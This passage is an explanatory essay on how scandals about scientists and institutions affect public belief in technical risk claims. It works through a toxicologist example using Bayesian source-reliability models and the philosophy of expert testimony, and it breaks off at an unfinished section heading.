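# How scandals about experts and institutions change public belief in technical risk claims

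## What a messenger scandal is, and what it could change

People learn about most technical dangers from scientists, companies or public agencies. When one of those sources is disgraced, the public has to decide whether to keep believing the claims it vouched for. Suppose a toxicologist has warned for years that a solvent in a town's drinking water causes kidney cancer. Someone leaks her emails, and in one she calls her critics idiots and tells a colleague she would rather not send them her data. A resident who reads this in the local paper knows nothing about solvents except what she has told the town, and he now wonders whether the water was ever dangerous.

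The leak is a messenger scandal, which is the public exposure of real or alleged wrongdoing, hidden interests or hypocrisy on the part of someone who vouches for a claim. The definition includes allegations because the public often reacts long before anyone has established what happened. The toxicologist's warning is a technical risk claim, meaning a factual claim about a danger that most people cannot check for themselves. The resident's credence is how probable he thinks the claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It may have been 0.8 before the leak. People disagree about whether it should be 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3 afterwards, and about what it will actually be.

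### Why people take risk claims on trust

The resident could try to look into the matter himself, but he would not get far. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains why. Hardwig, a philosopher, lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. A layperson has not done the inquiry that would produce the evidence, and he lacks the training and perhaps the talent to do it. He cannot assess the merits of the expert's findings and may not even understand them. But he can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig calls this reliance epistemic dependence and argues that it is usually rational, since a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

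The resident cannot escape this dependence by asking other experts about the toxicologist, because he then relies on them as well. Specialists also depend on other experts. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

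The toxicologist believes the warning because she has evidence about kidneys, while the resident believes it because he has evidence that she knows what she is talking about. A scandal can therefore destroy his reason without weakening hers, and he cannot easily tell whether this has happened.

Hardwig allows some ad hominem arguments, which try to undermine a claim by attacking the person who makes it. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He argues that such charges matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers because peers can test a biased argument on its merits, while laypeople can only decide whether to accept it.

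### Four kinds of scandal

Hardwig's examples suggest that the kind of wrongdoing matters. The most direct kind is misconduct in the research at issue. If the toxicologist invented her tumour counts, the scandal damages her reputation and also removes part of the evidence for the warning. In a recent case from behavioural science, bloggers published evidence of possible fraud in four papers by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. They had earlier raised suspicions about a study by Dan Ariely of Duke University. *How does a fraud scandal impact trust in science?* (Eliezer, Garzon and Goulart, 2024) describes a planned experiment about the affair with entrants to a Brazilian economics competition for students. One group would read only about the accusations. Another would also read how investigators gathered the evidence and how institutions responded. The comparison is sensible because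 people who read that a scientist may have cheated also learn that someone was checking the research.

Misconduct can also occur in research other than the work behind the claim. Suppose the toxicologist faked results in an old paper on pesticides, but her solvent data are sound. When this comes out, the resident learns something about her honesty but nothing directly about the solvent. How a scandal is classified depends on the claim being judged, so for the pesticide claim, the same scandal is misconduct in the research at issue.

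A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that could bias what a source says. For example, a company that sells water filters might pay for the toxicologist's laboratory. She may have done her work without fault, and the scandal may be only that she didn't disclose the money.

The remaining kind of scandal involves private conduct or hypocrisy. An affair with a colleague has no bearing on a claim about kidney cancer, and Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer include nothing like it, but people seem to count it anyway. Medvecky and Curtin, in *Scientists Behaving Badly*, gave participants an expert's account of a debated theory and reported that unrelated immoral acts affected how people judged the scientific claims. Hypocrisy is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. If the toxicologist keeps giving her own children tap water, a neighbour might reasonably ask whether she believes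 the warning.

Real scandals seldom fit into one category. The leaked email shows bad manners, which are private conduct, and also a reluctance to share data, which her critics will call research misconduct. Much of the public argument after a leak is about whether it revealed private conduct or research misconduct.

### Three outcomes that surveys blur

After the leak, the resident may trust the toxicologist less, trust toxicologists or the university that employs her less, or become less confident that the solvent causes cancer. News reports tend to group trust in the person, trust in the institution or field, and confidence in the claim together as "trust in science".

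Two invented survey questions show how trust in experts or institutions can change separately from belief about a risk. The first borrows its wording from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the public's best interests. The second is about the water.

| Invented question | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| How much confidence do you have in the toxicologist to act in the best interests of the public? (share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount") | 70% | 45% |
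| How likely is it that the solvent in the town's water causes kidney cancer? (average answer) | 65% | 65% |

A newspaper that saw only the first row could wrongly report that the town had lost faith in the warning. Both rows could be true for several reasons. The residents may also have heard the warning from the state health department, or they may have made up their minds years ago and forgotten who persuaded them. They may also think that a scientist's rudeness doesn't affect the ability to count tumours.

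Most of the well-known survey series resemble the first row. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, report that 77% of US adults are at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's best interests, down from 87% in April 2020. These figures measure trust in a group of people and do not show whether anyone changed their mind about vaccines, the climate or any other specific issue.

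Survey answers about trust in science vary with the question asked. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 80% of Americans agreed that the findings of US scientists had benefited the country in the past decade, but only 53% agreed that scientists give the public unbiased conclusions about their area of inquiry. In Britain, Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey in which 63% of adults rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher. Fewer gave that rating to scientists who work in government (42%) or in private companies (34%). *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) cites a different British survey, in which only 40% thought the science information they hear is "generally true". The 63% and 40% figures are compatible, because a person can trust scientists and still doubt much of what is presented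 to them as science.

Trust in a person and trust in an institution can also change separately. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that Americans kept their confidence in their own doctors and other providers through August 2026, although their confidence in the three main federal health agencies as sources of trustworthy information had fallen during 2025. Sometimes a loss of trust spreads from one to the other. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) found that telling Trump supporters that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president lowered their trust in the journal and, by considerably less, their trust in US scientists. A scandal can even raise trust in other individuals. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Schwarz and Bless, 1992), students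 who were asked to recall politicians involved in a scandal then rated politicians in general as less trustworthy but three particular politicians as more trustworthy, apparently because the three looked good by comparison. The study had only 32 participants, but it is a reason not to assume that a scandal always lowers trust in others.

One experiment measured trust in individual scientists, trust in scientists generally, and agreement with a scientific claim. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder, in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, showed 1,246 Germans social media posts by fictitious scientists, with or without abusive comments underneath. On a five-point scale, average trust in the attacked scientists was 3.39 among people who saw the abuse and 3.65 among those who did not. Trust in scientists generally hardly differed (3.71 against 3.69),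 and agreement with one scientist's claim that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition did not differ reliably (3.35 against 3.27).

Overall belief in the claim stayed flat because two effects roughly cancelled. People who trusted the scientist less believed the claim less, but the abuse also had a small effect in the opposite direction. Participants had seen insults from strangers, which are much weaker than evidence of wrongdoing, and they read the claim only later in the questionnaire. The experiment therefore shows that the three outcomes can diverge, but it provides little evidence of how far they would diverge after a serious scandal.

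### What the messenger was saying

A scandal that weakens belief in a claim could make the public more worried or less, depending on the messenger's role. If people give the messenger's word less weight, their belief in the claim should move back towards what it would have been had the messenger never spoken.

The toxicologist was warning of a danger, so discounting her word lowers belief in that danger. Climategate, the 2009 release of climate scientists' private emails, was a scandal of this kind. If the disgraced expert is instead the solvent manufacturer's own scientist, who had assured the town that the water was safe, residents who stop listening to him should become more worried. The sugar industry's payments to researchers who played down sugar's part in heart disease are an example of this second kind.

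A messenger may also be judging between rival explanations. For example, everyone might agree that the town has too many cases of kidney cancer but disagree about whether the solvent or a farm pesticide caused them. A state epidemiologist might blame the pesticide and then be caught up in a scandal. If those are the only two explanations being considered, their probabilities add up to 1, so any fall in the pesticide's probability raises the solvent's by the same amount. Alarm about cancer in the town need not change. Experts who weighed a natural origin of COVID-19 against a laboratory accident had this role.

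Anyone who averages the effects of many scandals on public worry without first sorting the messengers by role could wrongly conclude that scandals have no effect, because increases in worry could cancel out decreases.

### What a before-and-after survey can show

Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence is a poll from before the scandal and another from after it. Suppose pollsters find an average credence in the solvent claim of 0.65 in March, before the leak in April, and 0.58 in a second sample in May. If the samples are good, belief in the town fell by 0.07. That result rules out some confident predictions, but it does not establish that the leak caused the fall.

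The effect of the leak is the difference between what the May respondents believe and what they would have believed in May without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so pollsters use the March average instead. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, show that the resulting error is the sum of four parts. The people who answer in May may differ from those who answered in March, perhaps because the leak made some residents too angry or too weary to take part. Other things may have happened between the surveys, such as the opening of a new filtration plant. People may have changed their views earlier because they expected the leak. And they may report their views less honestly in one survey than in the other, for instance if believing the toxicologist has become embarrassing. Anticipation should be negligible in most scandals because the public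 does not expect them, although a politician who expects exposure may start repairing the damage early and so affect the earlier survey too.

Researchers can reduce these errors by asking the same people twice, which removes the differences between samples, but respondents may repeat their earlier answers. A long series of polls is better than a pair because it shows how much the results normally vary. The textbook chapter *One-Group Designs* illustrates this with student absences that drop the week a teacher starts taking attendance. Absences had risen and fallen by as much in other weeks, so the drop is weak evidence that taking attendance had an effect.

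Occasionally a scandal breaks during a survey, and researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, set out the assumptions under which such a comparison shows an event's effect. These assumptions fail fairly often. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, reports on more than 45 million placebo tests with survey data from 40 countries. The standard methods gave false positives at more than double the intended 5% rate, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and opinions were already drifting.

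Pew's figures show the difficulty on a larger scale. The percentage fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in the latest survey, and most of the decline had happened by December 2021. The full period included a pandemic, two changes of president and many scandals, so no one could tell from those numbers alone how much of the decline a particular leaked email caused. Experiments avoid the problem by deciding at random who hears about a scandal, but they usually use a made-up one that participants read about for a few minutes.

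There are three competing views about how a scandal affects belief, or how it should. The first is that people have good reason to doubt a claim when its source is discredited, because the source's word was most of the evidence the public had. The second is that people should judge the claim separately from its messenger, using evidence that the scandal may not have affected. The third is only a prediction that scandals leave most people's beliefs about a danger roughly unchanged, whatever happens to the messenger's reputation.

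## The view that a discredited source is a good reason to doubt the claim

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears. When he opens his eyes, he sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. He loses his reason for believing the descriptions, although nothing about the cars has changed.

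On the first of the three views, a scandal about the source of a technical risk claim can be a good reason to doubt the claim. If a resident learns that a toxicologist is less reliable than he thought, but stays just as confident in what the toxicologist told him, his confidence no longer matches his evidence.

Logic textbooks list the ad hominem argument as a fallacy, which suggests that a resident judging a risk claim should ignore a scandal about its source. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, reply that who is speaking is often critical to judging an argument rationally. Advice about a medical treatment should count for more from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. Classical logic cannot represent that difference because it deals only with statements that are clearly true or false. Probability theory can represent it, and can also be used to work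 out how much the resident should change his mind.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of their competence (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A scandal usually supplies evidence about interests or past conduct. Goldman thinks that if only one expert has a reason to lie, the novice should trust that expert much less. Interests can also distort sincere opinions, and they are among the easier things for an outsider to find out.

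He suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can check some expert statements after the event. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Risk claims seldom allow such a check. A cancer caused by the solvent might take decades to appear, and the residents could not tell it from a cancer with another cause. Without a track record, the residents have to rely more on what they can learn about the toxicologist's honesty and interests.

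Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. Her criteria are expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus. She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked data, misleading statistics and false accusations against opponents all count against a person's honesty. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other researchers. People fail this test if they withhold data for no good reason, avoid peer review, or keep repeating a refuted claim without replying to the refutation. Anderson's example is someone who says that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of whale ancestors,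 and then repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this person has not responded to the palaeontologist's evidence.

By these criteria, the insults in the toxicologist's email are irrelevant, but her reluctance to share data matters unless she had a good reason, such as protecting patients' privacy. The resident may not be able to find out whether she had one. Anderson's tests are easiest to apply when the wrongdoing is well documented, which it often isn't in the first weeks of a scandal.

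### How far credence should fall

The resident can use these criteria to conclude that he should trust the toxicologist less, but he needs a model to work out whether his credence should fall to 0.7 or to 0.4. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) presents one for scientific instruments that may be faulty, and it works equally well for people.

In the model, the source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true.

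Suppose the claim is true. The toxicologist might assert it because she is reliable, which has probability r, or she might be unreliable and assert it anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. The total is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, a reliable source would deny it, so the only way she could have come to assert it is by being unreliable, with probability (1 − r)a. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable her warning is if the claim is true than if it is false, is therefore

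[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a].

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, the resident multiplies his odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose his prior, meaning his credence before the toxicologist spoke, was 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that r is 0.8 and a is 0.5, so that an unreliable toxicologist's word is no more informative than a coin toss. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises his odds to 27 to 7 and his credence to 0.79.

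Now a scandal cuts r to 0.4. The ratio falls to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, the odds become even, and his credence should fall to 0.50. That removes more than half of the increase from the warning, but he should still take the claim more seriously than if she had said nothing. A newcomer who starts from the same prior and learns of the warning and the scandal on the same day should also end up at 0.50, which for him is an increase.

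The loss also depends on how strong the reported evidence was. Suppose the toxicologist reports only that exposed rats developed tumours. If this result has a probability of 0.9 when the solvent is dangerous to people and 0.1 when it is not, the same scandal lowers credence from 0.66 to 0.45. If the rat result were weaker evidence, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, credence would fall only from 0.37 to 0.33. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a multiplicative relationship between source and content, in which a source's unreliability matters more when her evidence would be strong if genuine.

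Real people are not all either infallible or random. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, lists the treatment of unreliable sources as randomizers among the model's limitations. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, accept that it is an idealisation but defend it as a minimal picture for an outsider, who typically knows almost nothing about how an unreliable source arrives at her claims. The exact figures above therefore deserve little weight, but the direction of the change does not depend on them, nor does the fact that it is partial. Whether people actually revise their beliefs this way is a question for experiments.

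### What the source stood to gain

Merdes and colleagues note that a need not be 0.5, so the model can also represent an unreliable source who leans towards one answer. This lets the resident account for motives. In the table, the prior stays at 0.30 and the same scandal cuts r from 0.8 to 0.4, but the source of the warning varies.

| Who warns that the solvent causes cancer | a | Credence before the scandal | Credence after |
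|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist paid by a water-filter company, who would give the warning whatever the truth | 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| A scientist with no stake either way | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| The solvent manufacturer's own scientist, who would rarely say this unless it were true | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The manufacturer's scientist is making a statement against interest. His warning was more convincing before the scandal, and it keeps about 70% of its effect afterward, compared with about 30% for the scientist paid by the filter company. This is because what people say is also evidence about whether they are reliable. After the scandal, the resident gives each scientist a 0.4 chance of being reliable. But an unreliable employee would hardly ever say that his employer's product causes cancer, so the warning raises the chance that the manufacturer's scientist is reliable to 0.67. The same calculation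 for the filter company's scientist lowers the chance to 0.17.

A scandal may also reveal only a motive. If the resident learns that a filter company paid the toxicologist but sees no sign that this affected her work, he might leave r at 0.8 and raise a from 0.5 to 1. His credence then falls from 0.79 to 0.68 rather than to 0.50.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. But if bias explains much of it, a company-sponsored report is weak evidence when it is favourable and strong evidence when it is unfavourable.

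The weak point of this reasoning is that the resident has to guess what the source wanted. A manufacturer's scientist who is about to join a competitor or sue his employer is not speaking against his interest, and a resident who assigns him a low value of a will be much too confident.

### When other sources agree

Few risk claims depend on one person. Suppose the state health department has studied the water separately and also says that the solvent causes cancer. The resident gives the department the same r and a as the toxicologist. If their reliabilities are independent, he multiplies the two likelihood ratios, and his credence before the scandal is 0.97. After a scandal that lowers r to 0.4 for the toxicologist alone, his credence is 0.90, so he should be only slightly less worried than before.

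The two sources might instead share one reliability, perhaps because both used the same laboratory test. If the test is sound, both are right, and if it is not, each is in effect tossing a coin. Their agreement is then weaker evidence even before the scandal, when credence in the claim is 0.88. A scandal about the test lowers trust in both sources, and credence drops to 0.61.

Claveau also criticises the original model for comparing only these extremes. Most cases lie between them. Toxicologists train at the same universities and review each other's papers, so a scandal about one might reasonably lower trust in another by a smaller amount. If the toxicologist's r falls to 0.4 and the department's to 0.6, with the reliabilities otherwise separate, credence is 0.80. Much of the disagreement over how a scandal should affect belief is about how much it should lower trust in other sources.

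A second person's agreement sometimes adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers should not count as extra witnesses, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Goldman shows that the same holds for a second expert who agrees with the first only some of the time, as long as she is no more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. If the health department merely repeated the toxicologist's press release, the resident's credence goes from 0.79 to 0.50, as it would if the department had said nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One reason for caution is that followers sometimes choose their leader well. If the department looked into several toxicologists before relying on this one,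 its choice is some evidence that she is good.

Independence is also not always an advantage. Bovens and Hartmann prove that two positive reports from one instrument can support a claim more than two from separate instruments. This can happen when instruments are unlikely to be reliable (low r) and unreliable ones rarely give positive reports (low a), because an unreliable instrument would then be unlikely to give two positive reports. The difference can be tiny, as when r is 0.4 and a is 0.1, where credence is 0.967 with one instrument and 0.962 with two.

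Anderson bases her advice about consensus on the number of experts. She thinks laypeople should accept a conclusion once trustworthy experts have converged on it, despite "a few instances of error or dishonesty" among them. The model supports this advice if the experts are reasonably independent. Suppose ten scientists each contribute a likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the resident's credence from 0.30 to 0.998. If one of them proves to be a complete fraud whose testimony has no evidential value, the credence falls to 0.995. The first view therefore supports a large loss of belief only when the disgraced source provided most of the evidence, or when the scandal gives people reason to doubt the other sources too.

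### Whether the scandal is evidence about this claim

The fall in r to 0.4 was an assumption, and the resident still has to decide whether the scandal justifies it. He can apply Bayes' theorem to the toxicologist's reliability as well. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 changes the odds that she is reliable from 4:1 to 2:3. The scandal justifies that change only if it was six times as likely for an unreliable source as for a reliable one.

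Faked tumour counts would easily meet that standard and would justify an even larger fall. Faked results in her old pesticide paper are less direct evidence, but Anderson counts past scientific dishonesty as a reason for distrust, and someone who invented data once might do so again. An affair with a colleague probably has a ratio close to 1, because there is little reason to think affairs are more common among toxicologists who get their science wrong. If so, r should stay where it was.

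How the wrongdoing came to light also matters. Suppose an opponent obtained ten thousand of the toxicologist's emails and published the worst. Most people's inboxes contain something that would look bad in a newspaper, so a bad email was likely to turn up whether or not she was reliable. If finding one was only twice as probable for an unreliable scientist, r falls to 0.67 and credence in the solvent claim to 0.68. The same email found in a random sample of ten would justify a bigger change, because so small a sample of a reliable scientist's emails would be much less likely to include one that bad.

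Selective exposure makes it especially hard to compare rival experts. Goldman says that a novice who has excellent evidence of one expert's bias, and no such evidence about the other, is justified in trusting the second more, other things being equal. But if leakers released only one side's emails, the lack of evidence against the other expert does very little to show that he is less biased. The resident would need to ask what a similar search of the manufacturer's emails would have found.

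### Why credence stops at the prior

Losing a reason to believe something is different from gaining a reason to disbelieve it. The resident's credence is a weighted average of two numbers. If the toxicologist is reliable, her warning is true and his credence should be 1. If she is unreliable, her warning carries no information and his credence should stay at his prior, 0.30. The weights are the probabilities, after he hears the warning, that she is reliable and that she is unreliable. After the scandal these are 0.29 and 0.71, so his credence should be 0.50.

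An average of 1 and 0.30 cannot be less than 0.30. As r falls towards 0, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and credence returns to the prior without going below it. At least in this model, a resident is mistaken if he concludes from the scandal that the water is safer than he thought before anyone warned him, because he is treating the loss of evidence for the claim as evidence against it.

This limit offers little protection when the danger is unfamiliar, because the prior may be very low. If the resident had begun at 0.05, the toxicologist's warning would have raised his credence to 0.32, and the scandal would bring it back to 0.11. He could then reasonably ignore a danger that he took seriously a week earlier. The prior also has to rest on evidence that the scandal does not affect. If he had reached 0.30 partly by reading a pamphlet that the toxicologist wrote anonymously, he should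 revise that figure too.

Credence should fall below the prior only under an added assumption, such as that the source tends to say the opposite of the truth. Hahn and colleagues point out that if people believe someone is a liar, they should think the opposite of what he says more likely. Merdes and colleagues describe a rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source's reliability can range from perfect accuracy through randomness to consistent lying. Suppose that after the scandal the resident gives the toxicologist a 0.2 chance of being reliable, a 0.4 chance of being a systematic liar and a 0.4 chance of answering at random. His credence is then 0.22. It falls below his prior only because he thinks she is more likely to be a systematic liar than a reliable scientist, and few scandals justify that belief. Someone with a financial interest in alarm will usually give the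 warning whether it is true or false. That makes her uninformative, with a equal to 1, so at worst her warning leaves his credence at the prior.

Alternatively, the wrongdoing may itself be evidence about the danger. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model assumes that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues defend this assumption for ordinary claims, since it would be absurd to suppose that whether vaccines cause autism affects the character of the person reporting it, but they allow for exceptions. Fraud in the research at issue seems to be an exception. A toxicologist whose honest data showed plenty of tumours would have had less need to invent any, so fraud is more probable if the solvent is harmless. If it is twice as probable, and her report no longer counts as evidence, the resident's credence should fall below 0.30, to 0.18.

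## The view that the claim should be judged apart from its messenger

Whether a solvent damages people's kidneys does not depend on what a toxicologist wrote in her emails. On the second view, the resident should ask what evidence there is about the solvent, and lower his credence only if the scandal undermines some of it. Most scandals would not change his credence. If her rats developed tumours, the publication of her insults does not alter that result. Someone who holds this view can accept that a discredited source's word is weaker evidence, but will maintain that the resident has other evidence to consider.

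### Attacks on people and attacks on origins

Logic textbooks traditionally support this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* lists three versions of the ad hominem fallacy. The abusive version rejects a view because of a bad quality in the person who holds it, such as rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands because she was arrested for hunting without a licence. The circumstantial version rejects a view because it suits the speaker's interests, such as dismissing a factory owner's studies showing legal levels of pollution as self-serving when they may still be sound. The third version, *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), rejects advice because the adviser does not follow it, such as ignoring a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does.

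A related error is the genetic fallacy, which the textbook chapter *Arguments X* defines as arguing that a claim is true or false solely because of its origin. The chapter uses the term only when the origin is an institution rather than a person. One of its examples is dismissing a *Wall Street Journal* report on tax cuts on the grounds that the paper always agrees with the Republicans. The fallacy overlooks the difference between how someone came up with an idea and what supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

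*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarises, then rejects, the textbooks' reasoning that showing a statement is wrong requires pointing out what is wrong with it, which a personal attack does not do. This reasoning works better for arguments than for testimony. If a toxicologist tells a resident that the water is dangerous and gives reasons he can assess, he doesn't need to know about her character, but without such reasons he can only assess her.

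In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Walton (2010) treats a personal attack as an argument that can be good or bad. Its quality depends on how strong the evidence for the accusation is, whether character is relevant to the discussion, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's word should count for less among all the evidence. Lawyers reasonably question a witness's honesty in court because the jury is relying on it. For charges of hypocrisy, Walton also asks whether the accused person can explain the inconsistency and whether her argument depends on her credibility.

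His example is a parent who tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that she smokes herself. If the child means that her argument is worthless, he is mistaken, because she might have good evidence that smoking causes lung disease. If he only doubts her sincerity, he has a point, although she could answer that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive. Similarly, if a toxicologist warns about tap water but gives it to her own children, her behaviour is a reason to doubt her sincerity, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of somebody else's count of cancer cases.

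### How an argument can replace its author's reputation

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes when an argument stops depending on the credibility of the person who makes it, under the slogan "argument screens off authority." One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to a claim. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate.

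Yudkowsky's argument about experts has the same structure:

1. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it.
2. Experts see this evidence and form their opinions in response.
3. An expert's opinion therefore tells a layperson about the claim only by indicating that such evidence exists.
4. A layperson who knows and understands the evidence itself learns nothing further from the opinion. In symbols, P(claim | evidence, opinion) = P(claim | evidence).

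The reverse does not hold. Someone who knows only the expert's opinion still has good reason to want to hear the evidence.

A calculation is the clearest case. Suppose the toxicologist writes that the town's water contains 30 micrograms of solvent per litre, that an adult drinks two litres a day, and that the safe limit is 40 micrograms a day. She concludes that adults in the town take in 60 micrograms a day, 50% above the limit. The resident might have been 98% sure that her arithmetic was right, and only 90% sure once the leak made her look careless. After he multiplies 30 by 2 himself, he is certain of the answer, and would remain certain even if she were convicted of fraud.

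Yudkowsky accepts that authority always carries some weight outside such simple cases. An experienced expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps in a technical argument depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire.

### When the evidence is itself testimony

The resident checked only the multiplication. The figure of 30 came from a laboratory and the figure of 40 from a regulator. If the toxicologist measured the water herself, the scandal gives him as much reason to doubt the 30 as it did before he checked the multiplication.

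The main objection to the second view is that laypeople seldom have the evidence itself, only somebody's report of it, and a dishonest scientist can invent results or leave some out. Step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument then does not apply, because the resident knows only what the scientist says the evidence is.

Laypeople can also be wrong about whether they have understood an argument. The essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends people who refuse to accept arguments they cannot refute. One example is Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money in return for an absurdly large but very unlikely reward. The essay's author has never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who fully accepts its conclusion, and calls this reluctance commendable. By the same reasoning, a resident who finds the toxicologist's paper convincing should not be too reassured, since a skilful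 fraud would also have written a convincing paper.

The reply is that the resident need not inspect the evidence personally if people who do not depend on the toxicologist have done so. The table uses the earlier example in which she reports only that exposed rats developed tumours, followed by the same scandal. It gives any second laboratory a 0.8 chance of being reliable, whether or not she is.

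| What the resident has to go on | Credence before the scandal | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the toxicologist's report of the tumours | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Her report, and the same result from a neutral laboratory | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Her report, and the same result from the manufacturer's laboratory, which if unreliable would report tumours only one time in ten | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| He has seen the tumours for himself | 0.79 | 0.79 |

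A single replication removes most of the scandal's effect, and a replication by a rival who hoped to find the opposite removes nearly all of it. The philosopher Levy makes a similar point about climate science, which he thinks constant scrutiny by dissenters has made stronger. Smaller checks also help. The resident could send a bottle of tap water to a commercial laboratory and get a figure for the solvent that does not depend on the toxicologist.

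Judging a claim apart from its messenger does not help if nobody has repeated the work, or if the second laboratory is not really independent of the first. For example, both may have used a strain of rats that develops tumours regardless of what the rats drink.

### When ordinary science looks scandalous

Some scandals reveal nothing worse than how scientists normally behave. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher John uses climate science to argue that openness about such behaviour can do harm. According to Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, John thinks that a layperson who accepts a scientific claim relies on two premises. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists' asserting something is that it meets their standards. The epistemological premise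 is that the layperson should accept a claim if it meets scientific standards. People who reject climate science usually accept the epistemological premise and doubt the sociological one. With astrology, most people reject the epistemological premise instead, because they see no reason to adopt astrologers' standards even if a forecast meets them.

John argues that people judge the sociological premise using a "folk philosophy of science" that bears little resemblance to real research. For instance, they may think that a good scientist drops a theory as soon as evidence turns against it. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, gives John's reply that a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until someone can gather enough evidence to test it. The Climategate emails included a refusal to share data with a critic and a remark about using a "trick"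 to "hide the decline". Moore says the emails looked like sharp practice to outsiders, but he, like the later inquiries, finds no fraud in them. rasmus (2011), in *The obvious answer*, reports that Ryghaug and Skjølsvold's study of the affair found climate science to be much like any other science.

In the source model, a sensible person can overreact because he has a mistaken picture of science. The resident may lower his estimate of the toxicologist's reliability from 0.8 to 0.4 because he thinks that 30% of unreliable scientists have such an email in their inboxes, compared with 5% of reliable ones. If the true figures are 60% and 50%, that estimate should fall only to 0.77, and his credence in her warning about the solvent should fall from 0.79 to 0.77, not to 0.50.

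This argument is a good defense of a scientist only if the ordinary practice is also sound. Figdor mentions the replication crisis in psychology, in which common research practices advanced careers while making published results less reliable. Anyone who learned about those practices had good reason to trust psychology less, and their being normal made the problem worse. Climategate probably also upset people without a naive picture of research. Raman and Pearce (2020) write in *Learning the lessons of Climategate* that the scientists' critics included researchers in other disciplines, the editor of *The Lancet* and the British government's chief scientific adviser. The environmental writer Monbiot argued in *The Real Climate Scandal* that nobody should need a freedom of information request to obtain the data behind a published article.

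### Whether this justifies concealment

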